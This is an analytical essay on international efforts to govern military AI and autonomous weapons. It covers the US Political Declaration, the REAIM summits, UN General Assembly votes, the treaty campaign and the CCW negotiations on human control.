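The State Department published the first version of its declaration on military use of AI and autonomy on 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve guidelines. No other government publicly signed that version (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). American officials then negotiated the wording with possible endorsers. When Vice President Kamala Harris announced the endorsements on 1 November, the text had ten measures and about thirty endorsers.

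| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" | Weaker |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing | Weaker |
| Switching off | States design systems so that they can deactivate them | States adopt "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as one example | Weaker |
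| Exports | Endorsers discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Nothing | Weaker |
| Records | Defence staff can audit methods and data | Methods and data are also transparent to defence staff | Stronger |
| Automation bias | Nothing | Training must reduce the risk | Stronger |

Depp attributes the loss of the nuclear clause to the new signatories, many of whom did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. He considers the other changes either improvements or exceedingly minor. That seems too generous, because one of them removed "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, from a document Washington wrote to spread American practice abroad. Any endorsers who were copying American doctrine were therefore not copying its main commitment on human control.

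The final text still gives people some responsibilities. Steene and Jenks (2023), in their paragraph-by-paragraph analysis, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, interpret "appropriate care" as including obedience to the law of armed conflict. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon. Anyone who uses or approves a system needs enough training to make "context-informed judgments" about it. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, as they do under the American directive, but this measure doesn't cover their use. An endorser could therefore buy the tank-hunting drone from the American case. It should provide senior oversight, trained operators, testing and some safeguard against malfunction, but nobody would have to approve each attack.

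The February text had "deliberate steps" to reduce bias, the Pentagon's wording from 2020, but the November text changed this to "proactive steps", the wording of NATO's 2021 principles. Depp reads the change as a sign that states want to fix bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that the allies preferred a phrase they had already endorsed. Under either explanation, the allies probably influenced the US text here, though elsewhere they followed the US lead.

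### What the summits asked for

The Hague summit's Call to Action was modest. The official text from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists "the issue of human involvement" among several worldwide concerns about military AI. Signatories also pledged "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems", according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). All the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia, including China, agreed to the Call, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

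Seoul's Blueprint for Action went further, stating that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility (text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*). The Blueprint also promised to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons (AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024)), in much the same words that Washington had dropped ten months earlier. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the United States endorsed the Blueprint and China did not. According to Afina, several Latin American governments, whose region has long campaigned against nuclear weapons, told the UN's 2025 consultations that they had held back from endorsing the Blueprint because of the nuclear promise.

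Pathways to Action, the REAIM text from A Coruña, is the most detailed of the three on procedure. It says states should assess risks before deployment, keep audit trails, review new weapons for legality and consider naming a chief officer for responsible AI. It also says that decision-support software "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should suit the context, the task, the technology and the people, including how tired they are. It contains neither the phrase "human control" nor the nuclear promise.

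In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore research school, argue that the missing nuclear promise is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why nobody took up a proposal for a binding agreement. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a voluntary sentence, since France and Britain endorsed Pathways to Action and had already made the nuclear promise in a joint statement with the United States. The objection from states without nuclear weapons may have mattered at least as much.

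### The adoption curve

Only two of the counts below come from a government's published list of names. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 45 states besides the United States, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The other counts come from officials' announcements, reporters and analysts. Their sources include Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, and two reports in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) and *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

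| Date | Text | Endorsers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US declaration, first version | The US alone | Depp |
| February 2023 | The Hague | 57 to 60, with over 80 states present | Just Security; Courthouse News |
| 1 November 2023 | US declaration, final version | 31 or 32 | Depp; Steene and Jenks |
| Mid-November 2023 | US declaration | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| March 2024 | US declaration | 54 | Akin Gump |
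| September 2024 | Seoul | About 60, with 96 states present | Lee; Dawn |
| 5 February 2026 | A Coruña | 35, with 85 states present | Dawn |
| 26 February 2026 | A Coruña | 40 | RSIS |
| Later in 2026 | A Coruña | 45 | Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The Hague figure is the least certain, but the discrepancy is not important. Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* puts it at over 50, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts it at more than 60.

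Fewer governments signed at A Coruña than at Seoul, but the drop was smaller than the headlines suggested. The widely reported figure of 35 was the count on the day, and Spain's later list included ten more governments. The fair comparison is therefore about 60 in Seoul with 45 in A Coruña. The share of attending states that signed was already falling before A Coruña, from up to three quarters in The Hague to about 63 per cent in Seoul, and it was 41 per cent on the day in A Coruña.

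None of these texts clearly passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of 65 states before support fell. The American declaration had reached 54 by March 2024, and the summit texts twice reached about 60. The tipping point is too rough to show that the summit texts failed because they were five signatures short, but support for these texts clearly did not grow as it did for the landmine treaty.

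### Allies, neighbours or technical leaders?

Of the 45 states that had joined the United States by mid-November 2023, 31 (69 per cent) were its treaty allies: 28 NATO members plus Australia, Japan and South Korea. This share could reflect alliance pressure, but it could equally reflect region, because most NATO members and most of the other signatories are in Europe. Sorting states by both alliance and region helps to separate the two explanations.

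| | Treaty allies that signed | Other states that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 27 of 29 | 9 of 20 |
| Rest of the world | 4 of 5 | 5 of about 140 |

Europe here includes Türkiye, Cyprus, Kosovo and the South Caucasus, and the allies outside it are Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. Alliance seems to make a large difference within each region, as does region among states that aren't allies.

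The result depends partly on how "ally" is defined, though. The United States also has older defence treaties with Thailand and much of Latin America, and none of those countries was on the list. A defence treaty by itself therefore predicts little about who signs. Day-to-day military cooperation probably predicts more, which could be because of soft pressure, habit, or American diplomats knowing whom to call. The table can't show which of these explanations is right.

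Technical capacity is a weaker explanation for who signed. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, noted that the endorsers included several leaders in AI development, such as Britain, France, Japan and Singapore. They also included Liberia, Malawi and San Marino, while China, India and Israel did not endorse. The 2025 consultations revealed differences in administrative capacity. Governments that already had a national policy on military AI found it easy to endorse the summit texts, and governments without one gave that as a reason for holding back. Some had no ministry with clear authority to endorse them, and in others the invitation went to two ministries, which then quarrelled. Afina concludes that refusing to sign often didn't reflect a lack of political will.

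### Why A Coruña drew fewer names

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of joint agreements. The RSIS analysts also cite the dispute over Greenland, and note that the summit took place months later than planned. Horowitz and Kahn argue more generally, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, that a government unsure of its relations with the United States or China next year has good reason not to sign a statement that either might oppose. Both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

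The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described competition between governments as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but fear limiting only themselves. Afina, who advised on the summit process, told Reuters that some states were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Her explanation has the advantage of predicting which governments would drop out, namely those that had signed vaguer texts and had not yet written their own rules.

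A further explanation is that states had moved to the United Nations, where the General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI since 2024. The RSIS analysts call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored those resolutions. Their objection doesn't fully answer the point, since many governments in the 2025 consultations said they would rather negotiate inside the UN, whoever sponsored the text, because its procedures are clear and everyone has a seat.

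This does little to explain why China and the United States, the two largest military powers, refused to sign. China signed in The Hague while recommending that states work through the UN, but has not signed a summit text since. The American refusal was less sudden than it looked, because the United States had already voted against holding informal talks on military AI in December 2025. The General Assembly approved the talks by 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

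The State Department's list and Spain's each have 45 states, but only 34 appear on both. Eleven states that signed the American declaration in 2023 are missing from Spain's list, and six of them are NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia. These six probably didn't follow Washington out because they depend on American protection, since all but Montenegro had co-sponsored the UN resolution that Washington voted against two months before the summit. Fear of Russia doesn't explain their absence either, since Finland and Norway, which border Russia, both signed, as did Ukraine. Slow paperwork is another possible explanation.

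The eleven newcomers on Spain's list are just as hard to explain by alliance pressure. Two of them, Norway and the Philippines, were the countries Depp had urged American diplomats to recruit first, but they endorsed a text the United States would not sign.

### What a cascade loses when its sponsor leaves

Granovetter's threshold model gives a rough idea of what to expect. The group of ten states that stalled at one adopter reaches ten if the first adopter is a sponsor that counts as two, but the effect of the sponsor's departure depends on when it leaves. If it leaves when only the two states with a threshold of 2 have joined, the count falls from 4 to 2. Those two states stay, but the state with a threshold of 3 does not join, so the norm stalls at two adopters. If the sponsor leaves after all ten have joined, the count is 9, which still meets the highest threshold, so no other state leaves.

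A sponsor's exit should therefore do the most damage early, and support should stall more than collapse. Support for the summit texts fits this pattern reasonably well. It had levelled off at around 60 signatories before the United States stepped back, and then fell by only about a quarter. Twenty-four NATO members signed at A Coruña even though the United States did not.

The fit is looser than it sounds, because the United States never sponsored the summits. The Netherlands and South Korea did, and they stayed. The declaration that Washington did sponsor provides no test, since a government signs it once and could then ignore it completely and remain on the list. Horowitz and Kahn already refer to its capacity-building work as "previously done" and suggest that the summits take some of it over. The summits ask governments to sign again each time, which is embarrassing when support falls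 but produces much better evidence.

### Are voluntary declarations worth having?

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, is among the strongest supporters of the American declaration. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, she calls it "incredibly significant" and sees it as a practical path toward binding agreement. She also says that everyone would agree to its measures, which makes it attractive but is also a weakness. Depp, who broadly supports the declaration, warns that signatures from governments that already agree only record an existing norm. He thinks it changes behaviour only if it draws in undecided governments in regions such as Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

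The strongest argument for the voluntary declarations is who takes part. The United States rejects binding rules on autonomous weapons, yet for two years it organised other governments around a written list of practices, and in The Hague it signed the same text as China. Horowitz and Kahn value the summits because they connect diplomats, who mostly discuss restrictions, with armed forces, which are already buying the technology. Endorsers of the American declaration also undertook to publish "appropriate information" about how they implement it, and in March 2024 representatives of 60 countries met in a plenary that planned three working groups. But "appropriate" leaves a government free to publish almost nothing, so whether this built a habit of reporting depends on what endorsers chose to release.

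There is some evidence that the summits affected national policy. Governments in the 2025 consultations said that the summit texts had informed their national strategies and legal reviews of weapons. Many African strategies appeared in 2024 and 2025, after the first regional meetings, and participants credited those meetings. Afina treats this as a sign of impact. It may be, but the participants were describing their own progress to the summits' organisers, and ministries had many other reasons to write an AI strategy in those years.

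Critics think the texts ask for too little. On the day the American declaration first appeared, experts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed it as a positive signal but considered it an inadequate response to lethal autonomous weapons. Human rights experts told Reuters that the Hague text was not binding and failed to address dangers such as AI-guided drones. According to Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), participants in The Hague agreed that responsible AI was important but not on what it was. Governments can therefore sign the same text while disagreeing about what "responsible" means. In the 2025 consultations, some wanted it to mean preventing AI from making weapons more lethal, while others thought that a responsible government had to acquire military AI, within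 the law.

The more serious criticism is that voluntary texts displace binding ones. Depp, who is sympathetic to the American declaration, describes it as an alternative vision offered "in the face of numerous calls for an international regime". DutchNews traces the summits, which produced voluntary texts, to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report a related worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate.

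If displacement were strong, states that sign voluntary texts would lose interest in negotiating, but on the whole they haven't. In September 2025, 42 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, without specifying whether it should be binding. Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 22 had joined that statement. Only 20 came from the rest of the world, which has about three times as many countries. Keen governments probably sign everything, so these figures can't show that voluntary texts encourage negotiation, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary texts reduce interest in it.

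Displacement is more plausible for small states. Several said in the consultations that they don't have the money or staff to take part properly in every forum, and that they prefer the UN when they have to choose.

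## Support for a treaty: regional conferences and UN votes

Governments that want binding rules have mostly worked through the UN and regional meetings, where small states can take part. In May 2013 one government was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and by September 2026, 130 supported a treaty of some kind. Most of the states that invest heavily in these weapons are not among them. The published totals also count several different things.

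### From a ban to a treaty with two tiers

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, a month after campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign's founders included Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, and they wanted a complete ban like the one on landmines. Support among governments grew slowly, from five by the first Geneva meeting in May 2014 (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See) to thirty on Human Rights Watch's list in August 2020.

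In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the user can't adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. It is easier to accept because, for example, a navy could agree to it and keep its Phalanx guns, which fire at missiles.

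By January 2024 more than 100 countries regarded a new treaty as necessary, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The figure of 130 comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring arm, but it publishes its list of states, so anyone can check the count. A bigger problem is that some of the growth comes from a wider definition of support. The thirty governments counted in 2020 had asked for a ban, while the 130 have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, which might permit most autonomous weapons under conditions.

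### What the regional meetings copied

Five conferences in fifteen months carried the idea around the world. Austria's, in Vienna, was open to all states and drew 144 of them.

| Meeting | Form of the text | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica, February 2023 | Communiqué by Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
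| Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023 | Declaration by the Caribbean Community | A binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| Manila, Philippines, December 2023 | Host's summary of an Indo-Pacific meeting | No joint commitment |
| Freetown, Sierra Leone, April 2024 | Communiqué by West African states | A binding instrument |
| Vienna, Austria, April 2024 | Chair's summary, which states could endorse | Urgent work towards a legal instrument to regulate these weapons |

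The repeated phrases are weaker evidence of copying than the passages NATO shares with the Pentagon. "Legally binding instrument" is a standard phrase in disarmament talks, and two drafters could easily have used it independently. The two-tier formula of "prohibitions and regulations" is better evidence, because most of the early supporters had wanted a plain ban. Governments that later asked for it had probably taken it from the Red Cross, from the campaign, or from each other. Caribbean governments had been invited to Belén seven months before they issued their own declaration, and campaigners and Red Cross staff travelled from one meeting to the next.

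The meetings probably changed more governments' positions in some regions than in others. About half of the thirty governments on the 2020 list were Latin American, so the Belén participants were largely stating jointly a position they already held. No member of the Caribbean Community was on that list, and Ghana was the only West African state. The communiqués from those two regions look much more like diffusion, apparently through emulation. Neither coercion nor learning fits well, because no great power was pressing for the policy and no government had yet seen a treaty on autonomous weapons work.

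A communiqué also commits a whole region at once, including governments that have never written a policy of their own. The count therefore jumps suddenly, but the jump is little evidence of how firmly any one government holds the view. The wording also became vaguer as the audience widened. At Vienna, with delegates from most of the world, the chair's central commitment mentioned regulation but left out the word "prohibitions".

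### Four years of votes in New York

Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2023. Resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, where all 193 member states can vote, and then to the full Assembly some weeks later. Each result below gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The countries named are from the full Assembly votes, as listed by Human Rights Watch for 2023, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* (2024) and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025.

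| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | In eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine. Elsewhere: China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye |
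| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total had recovered from a dip to 156, but turnout explains most of the movement up to 2025. Support has been close to its maximum from the start, with between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that voted or abstained in favour on all six occasions in the table.

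Support for the UN resolutions could start so high because the sponsors asked for so little. In 2023 they wanted a report from the Secretary-General. In 2024 they added two days of informal talks in New York, after what Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes as a successful effort by a few highly militarised states to cut back the text. In 2025 they dropped the New York talks and asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Many governments that voted yes in 2023 did not support a treaty. The United States, for example, backed the resolution but rejected any process that might compete with the CCW talks in Geneva. The votes therefore can't be read as a count of treaty supporters, although commentators often use them that way.

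The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the objections raised in 2023. Russia said the text covered only the risks of these weapons and ignored that they can outperform a human operator and reduce error, and it rejected both a treaty and a moratorium. China thought a second forum would do harm and complained that the drafters had confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Iran also wanted a clearer definition. Türkiye's delegate borrowed the campaigners' phrase, saying that weapons without "meaningful human control" are undesirable and conflict with the law, but he abstained because he thought existing law should be enough without the treaty that campaigners want.

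India stands out among the 2023 opponents because it is aligned with neither Russia nor the United States, and because an Indian ambassador chaired the Geneva group in its first two years. Its delegate argued that Geneva was the place to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, that states still had to agree on definitions, and that a parallel process would waste effort. India also cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It most likely objected to the paragraph's mention of human rights law, since it also voted against a paragraph noting a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology.

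India's resistance has softened. It abstained in 2024, and in 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the full Assembly, so it either voted yes or stayed away. Eight of the fifteen states that abstained in 2024, including the three Baltic states, Romania and Ukraine, likewise neither opposed nor abstained a year later. The 2025 sponsors had dropped the New York talks, so an objection to that forum may explain many of the 2024 abstentions. This objection fits India's interests as well as its stated argument, since India can block a decision in Geneva but not in New York.

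Some of the other votes follow alliances. Belarus and Mali both had Russian forces or mercenaries on their territory and voted with Russia in 2023. North Korea moved from abstaining to opposing in 2024, the year it signed a defence treaty with Russia and sent troops to fight for Russia.

### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the first resolution, did not oppose or abstain on the second, and voted against the third in 2025. The third resolution's wording may partly explain that vote, since it mentioned future negotiations, which Washington has never wanted, but other American votes that autumn suggest this was a secondary reason. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, found that American diplomats also voted against resolutions on outer space, development and environmental norms that the committee had recently been adopting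 without a vote. On a separate resolution on military AI, which the United States had backed in 2024, the diplomats warned of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The new administration was opposing UN rule-making in general, including on autonomous weapons.

This is another test of alliance pressure. None of the other 31 NATO members joined the United States in voting no. Poland and Türkiye abstained, but both had already done so before Washington switched. The states that moved in the same direction as the United States were Israel, Burundi and Argentina. Israel went from abstaining to voting no, and Burundi, which had neither abstained nor voted no in 2024, also voted no. Argentina told the First Committee in 2023 that it was co-sponsoring a proposal for a binding protocol, but abstained two years later. President Javier Milei, an ally of Donald Trump,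 had taken office in between, so the change may be due as much to Argentine politics as to American influence.

### Counting the states ready to negotiate

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in the CCW for 42 states, which said that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to move towards them. Supporters of negotiations have been counting the states that take this position, which is narrower than general sympathy for a treaty.

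| Date | States | What they had said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Joined Brazil's statement |
| November 2025 | 46 | The same, after Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined |
| March 2026 | 72 | The same in substance, in individual or group statements |
| September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | The same, after four more joined an updated statement |
| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a legally binding instrument |

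Automated Decision Research produced the figures for 2026 up to September from a running list, adding a state when its own delegate spoke in favour or when a group spoke on its behalf, as the African Group did in March. It doesn't report asking governments to confirm earlier statements, and the 76 states spoke about slightly different versions of the draft. Only 47 states signed Brazil's updated statement in September. The two figures are compatible, but 47 is the safer estimate of how many governments would have signed something that week.

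Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the figure of 98 halfway through the November Review Conference. The figure doesn't continue the earlier series, because the 42 states had left open whether the result should be legally binding. The difference between 130 and 98 doesn't mean that 32 states changed their minds, because the 130 is a cumulative count of statements by parties and non-parties since monitoring began, while the 98 presumably reflects positions on the decision before the conference.

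Seventy parties is a politically important number because it exceeds the majority needed to get around the treaty's consensus rule. Under Article 8, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128), a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the CCW can attend. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) sets out this option. But a government that says it is ready to negotiate by consensus may not be ready to negotiate over the objections of the United States and Russia. The Review Conference ended in November with a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument.

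Support for a treaty is lower among the governments that speak most in the talks. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 most active countries at the March 2026 session. Half of them (13) backed a binding instrument, nearly a third (eight) opposed one, and five had not declared a position. Among all states, about two thirds were in favour and roughly one in sixteen was opposed.

### Is this a cascade?

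Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons passed the tipping point of 65 states between August 2020 and January 2024. It later grew from just over 100 states to 130 in more than two and a half years. Support for the landmine ban grew much faster, doubling to more than 120 states in seven months of 1997. Some slowing is natural when two thirds of states have already agreed. But the landmine figure counts states that signed a treaty obliging them to destroy their stocks, whereas a government can join the 130 by stating its support in a speech.

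Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition is that critical states accept the norm. Among the governments that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained, Human Rights Watch named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. Of these five states plus the United States and Russia, three voted against the December 2025 resolution, three abstained, and India did neither.

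Some arms producers support a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* lists Norway, Pakistan, Spain and Sweden among the states ready to negotiate. Competition alone does not easily explain Pakistan's support, because its main rival, India, has resisted a treaty throughout. A weaker rival may, however, have more to gain from a limit that binds both sides. No major producer has yet given up autonomous weapons in the way that Britain and France gave up landmines in 1997.

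The growth in support fits a cascade among states with little to give up, which then met resistance from states with a lot to give up. It is a real change in diplomatic opinion, and it is also roughly what one would expect if states decided whether to join based more on what they would give up than on how many others had already agreed.

### What landmines suggest about the holdouts

A treaty can be useful even if major states stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty, yet several non-members changed their behaviour. India's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that his country observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines and has stopped making mines that detectors can't find. Singapore suspended exports of some mines in 1996, extended the ban to all of them in 1998, and later made it indefinite. The United States barely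 used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. More than fifty countries once produced them, and by the early 2020s about a dozen still did.

It is hard to know how much of this the treaty caused. India attributes its rule on detectable mines to a CCW protocol instead, which accommodates the needs of states with long borders. Singapore's first moratorium came a year before the treaty. Both measures could still reflect the stigma that campaigners had been building since the early 1990s, but they show that governments sometimes accept partial limits that let them keep the weapon.

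The norm against landmines had seemed settled for twenty years, but it has weakened since 2022. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and Ukraine has declared its own treaty obligations suspended, which the treaty doesn't permit. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, had begun to withdraw from the treaty and abstained on the annual landmine resolution in 2025. Poland cited the need for a "credible defense posture", and Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime. Abstentions in the First Committee rose from 16 in 2023 to 23 in 2025. The norm weakened fastest among the states that most feared Russia, which had never accepted it.

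A treaty on autonomous weapons could still do some good without the big producers, since states outside a treaty may partly restrain themselves. It could perhaps discourage exports or weapons that target people. But the landmine treaty kept its members for a quarter of a century partly because mines mattered little to their defence. Autonomous drones matter a great deal to the countries nearest Russia, which would be tempted to leave such a treaty much sooner.

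### Whether the campaign borrowed the wrong strategy

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that Stop Killer Robots had modelled itself on the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and that this model was unlikely to work again. A landmine is an object that a treaty can name and an inspector can examine, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A drone that waits for its operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't.

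They also doubted the campaign's legal argument. Campaigners against landmines could show that a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. That charge holds against a machine that selects targets only while its software is bad at telling them apart, and a government can answer that better software is coming. In earlier work they had urged campaigners to put human dignity first, because the objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person doesn't weaken as the machine improves. They thought a treaty should centre on a positive duty to keep human control over any weapon, instead of a ban on a category that nobody could define.

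First, the campaign has largely taken this advice. Its 2026 demands centre on rules for meaningful human control, with a prohibition on systems that target people, and its objection to "digital dehumanisation" is an argument about dignity. The Red Cross limits on time, area and type of target also restrict how armies use a function, so they apply without anyone having to define a class of weapons. But the function has also proved hard to define, as the dispute over the word "identify" shows, so the shift to regulating functions has not removed the problem of definition.

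The ICRC (2026) also points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, so campaigners don't need thousands of victims before they can win. The precedent is narrow, though, because armies gave up only one use of lasers and lost little by it. Stop Killer Robots now also cites harm from the reported use of military AI in Gaza and Iran. But those reports mostly concern software that recommends targets to people, which the treaty it wants would leave largely unrestricted.

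Stop Killer Robots argues that the choice of forum matters less than starting, and that willing states should go ahead without the rest, as they did with landmines. After the CCW produced only weak limits on mines in 1996, a group of governments took the issue outside it and negotiated the landmine treaty among themselves. Petrova's finding that great-power opposition partly helped the landmine norm gives this strategy some support. The strongest reason for doubt is Rosert and Sauer's point about functions. People can dig up mines laid by a state outside the landmine treaty and publish the photographs, but if a state outside a treaty on autonomous weapons lets its drones choose their own targets, the evidence may be a software setting that only its own armed forces can read.

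## The Geneva text: how 128 states agreed on words

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva adopted a report containing agreed "elements" on autonomous weapons, including a paragraph on the human role (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). None of the 128 parties blocked it, although they range from Austria to Russia. The Geneva talks have always included the United States and Russia, and either can block a decision, whereas a treaty written only by willing states would probably leave both out. If national positions are converging anywhere, it should be visible in this report.

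### What states had agreed before 2024

The Group agreed early on that states must retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. In 2019 the Group adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of them carried over from the year before. The new one said that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with "applicable international law, in particular" humanitarian law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on its setting and capabilities.

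The phrase commits states to little, because it covers both an operator who approves each target and a technician who loads a target profile a week before the attack. The word "control" appears in the 2019 principles only in the expression "a responsible chain of human command and control", which describes how armies are organised and would apply equally to a rifle or a drone. In other respects the principles were broader than what came later. They included ethical perspectives as a guide for the Group's work and called for risk assessment during the design and development of weapons.

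The next substantial text came in May 2023. Pakistan's delegate, who was attending his first session, recalled in a United Nations transcript from March 2026 that delegates were still sitting at one or two in the morning, answering whether they could "live with" each passage. By the end, he said, they had deleted almost everything. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the adopted text still included a requirement that states comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, and a recommendation that they limit, when necessary, its targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts on human control borrowed heavily from that list of limits.

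### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, who became chair in 2024, tried to avoid another such night by working on a single draft for nearly all of his three-year mandate. He introduced this "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and revised it after each round of comments, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. Digital Watch reports that a November 2024 version already treated human judgement and control as essential to a weapon's use and effects. In 2025 he circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and on the critical functions of these weapons, which are identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

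By 18 December 2025, the phrase opened a fairly detailed clause in the GGE on LAWS text. Under that clause, such judgement and control is "needed to ensure the use and effects" of the weapons comply with international law, and five measures follow. The three described earlier are limits on targets, time and area; a bar on the machine rewriting its own mission; and a way to switch it off. Of the other two, one would have a person in the chain of command assess legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations", and the other would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

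The clause describes human control as "needed to ensure" compliance, which makes it a means of obeying the law, so a government that believes it can comply by other means could argue that it does not need human control. The draft says that states "should" take the five measures, whereas elsewhere it describes indiscriminate weapons, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, as "prohibited". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that most participants welcomed the December text as a good basis for negotiation, but that a few wanted it to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control.

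By July 2026, when the chair turned the rolling text into a draft report, he had dropped the measure on perimeters and military objects. The ICRC protested because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians when the weapon detects it, whereas a tank is always a military object. The draft added requirements that the weapons' targeting functions be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as requirements of traceability and explainability. None of those four terms appears in the December version. On 2 September, Mexico's delegate welcomed the "introduction" of predictability, explainability and traceability (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026), which also suggests that they were new.

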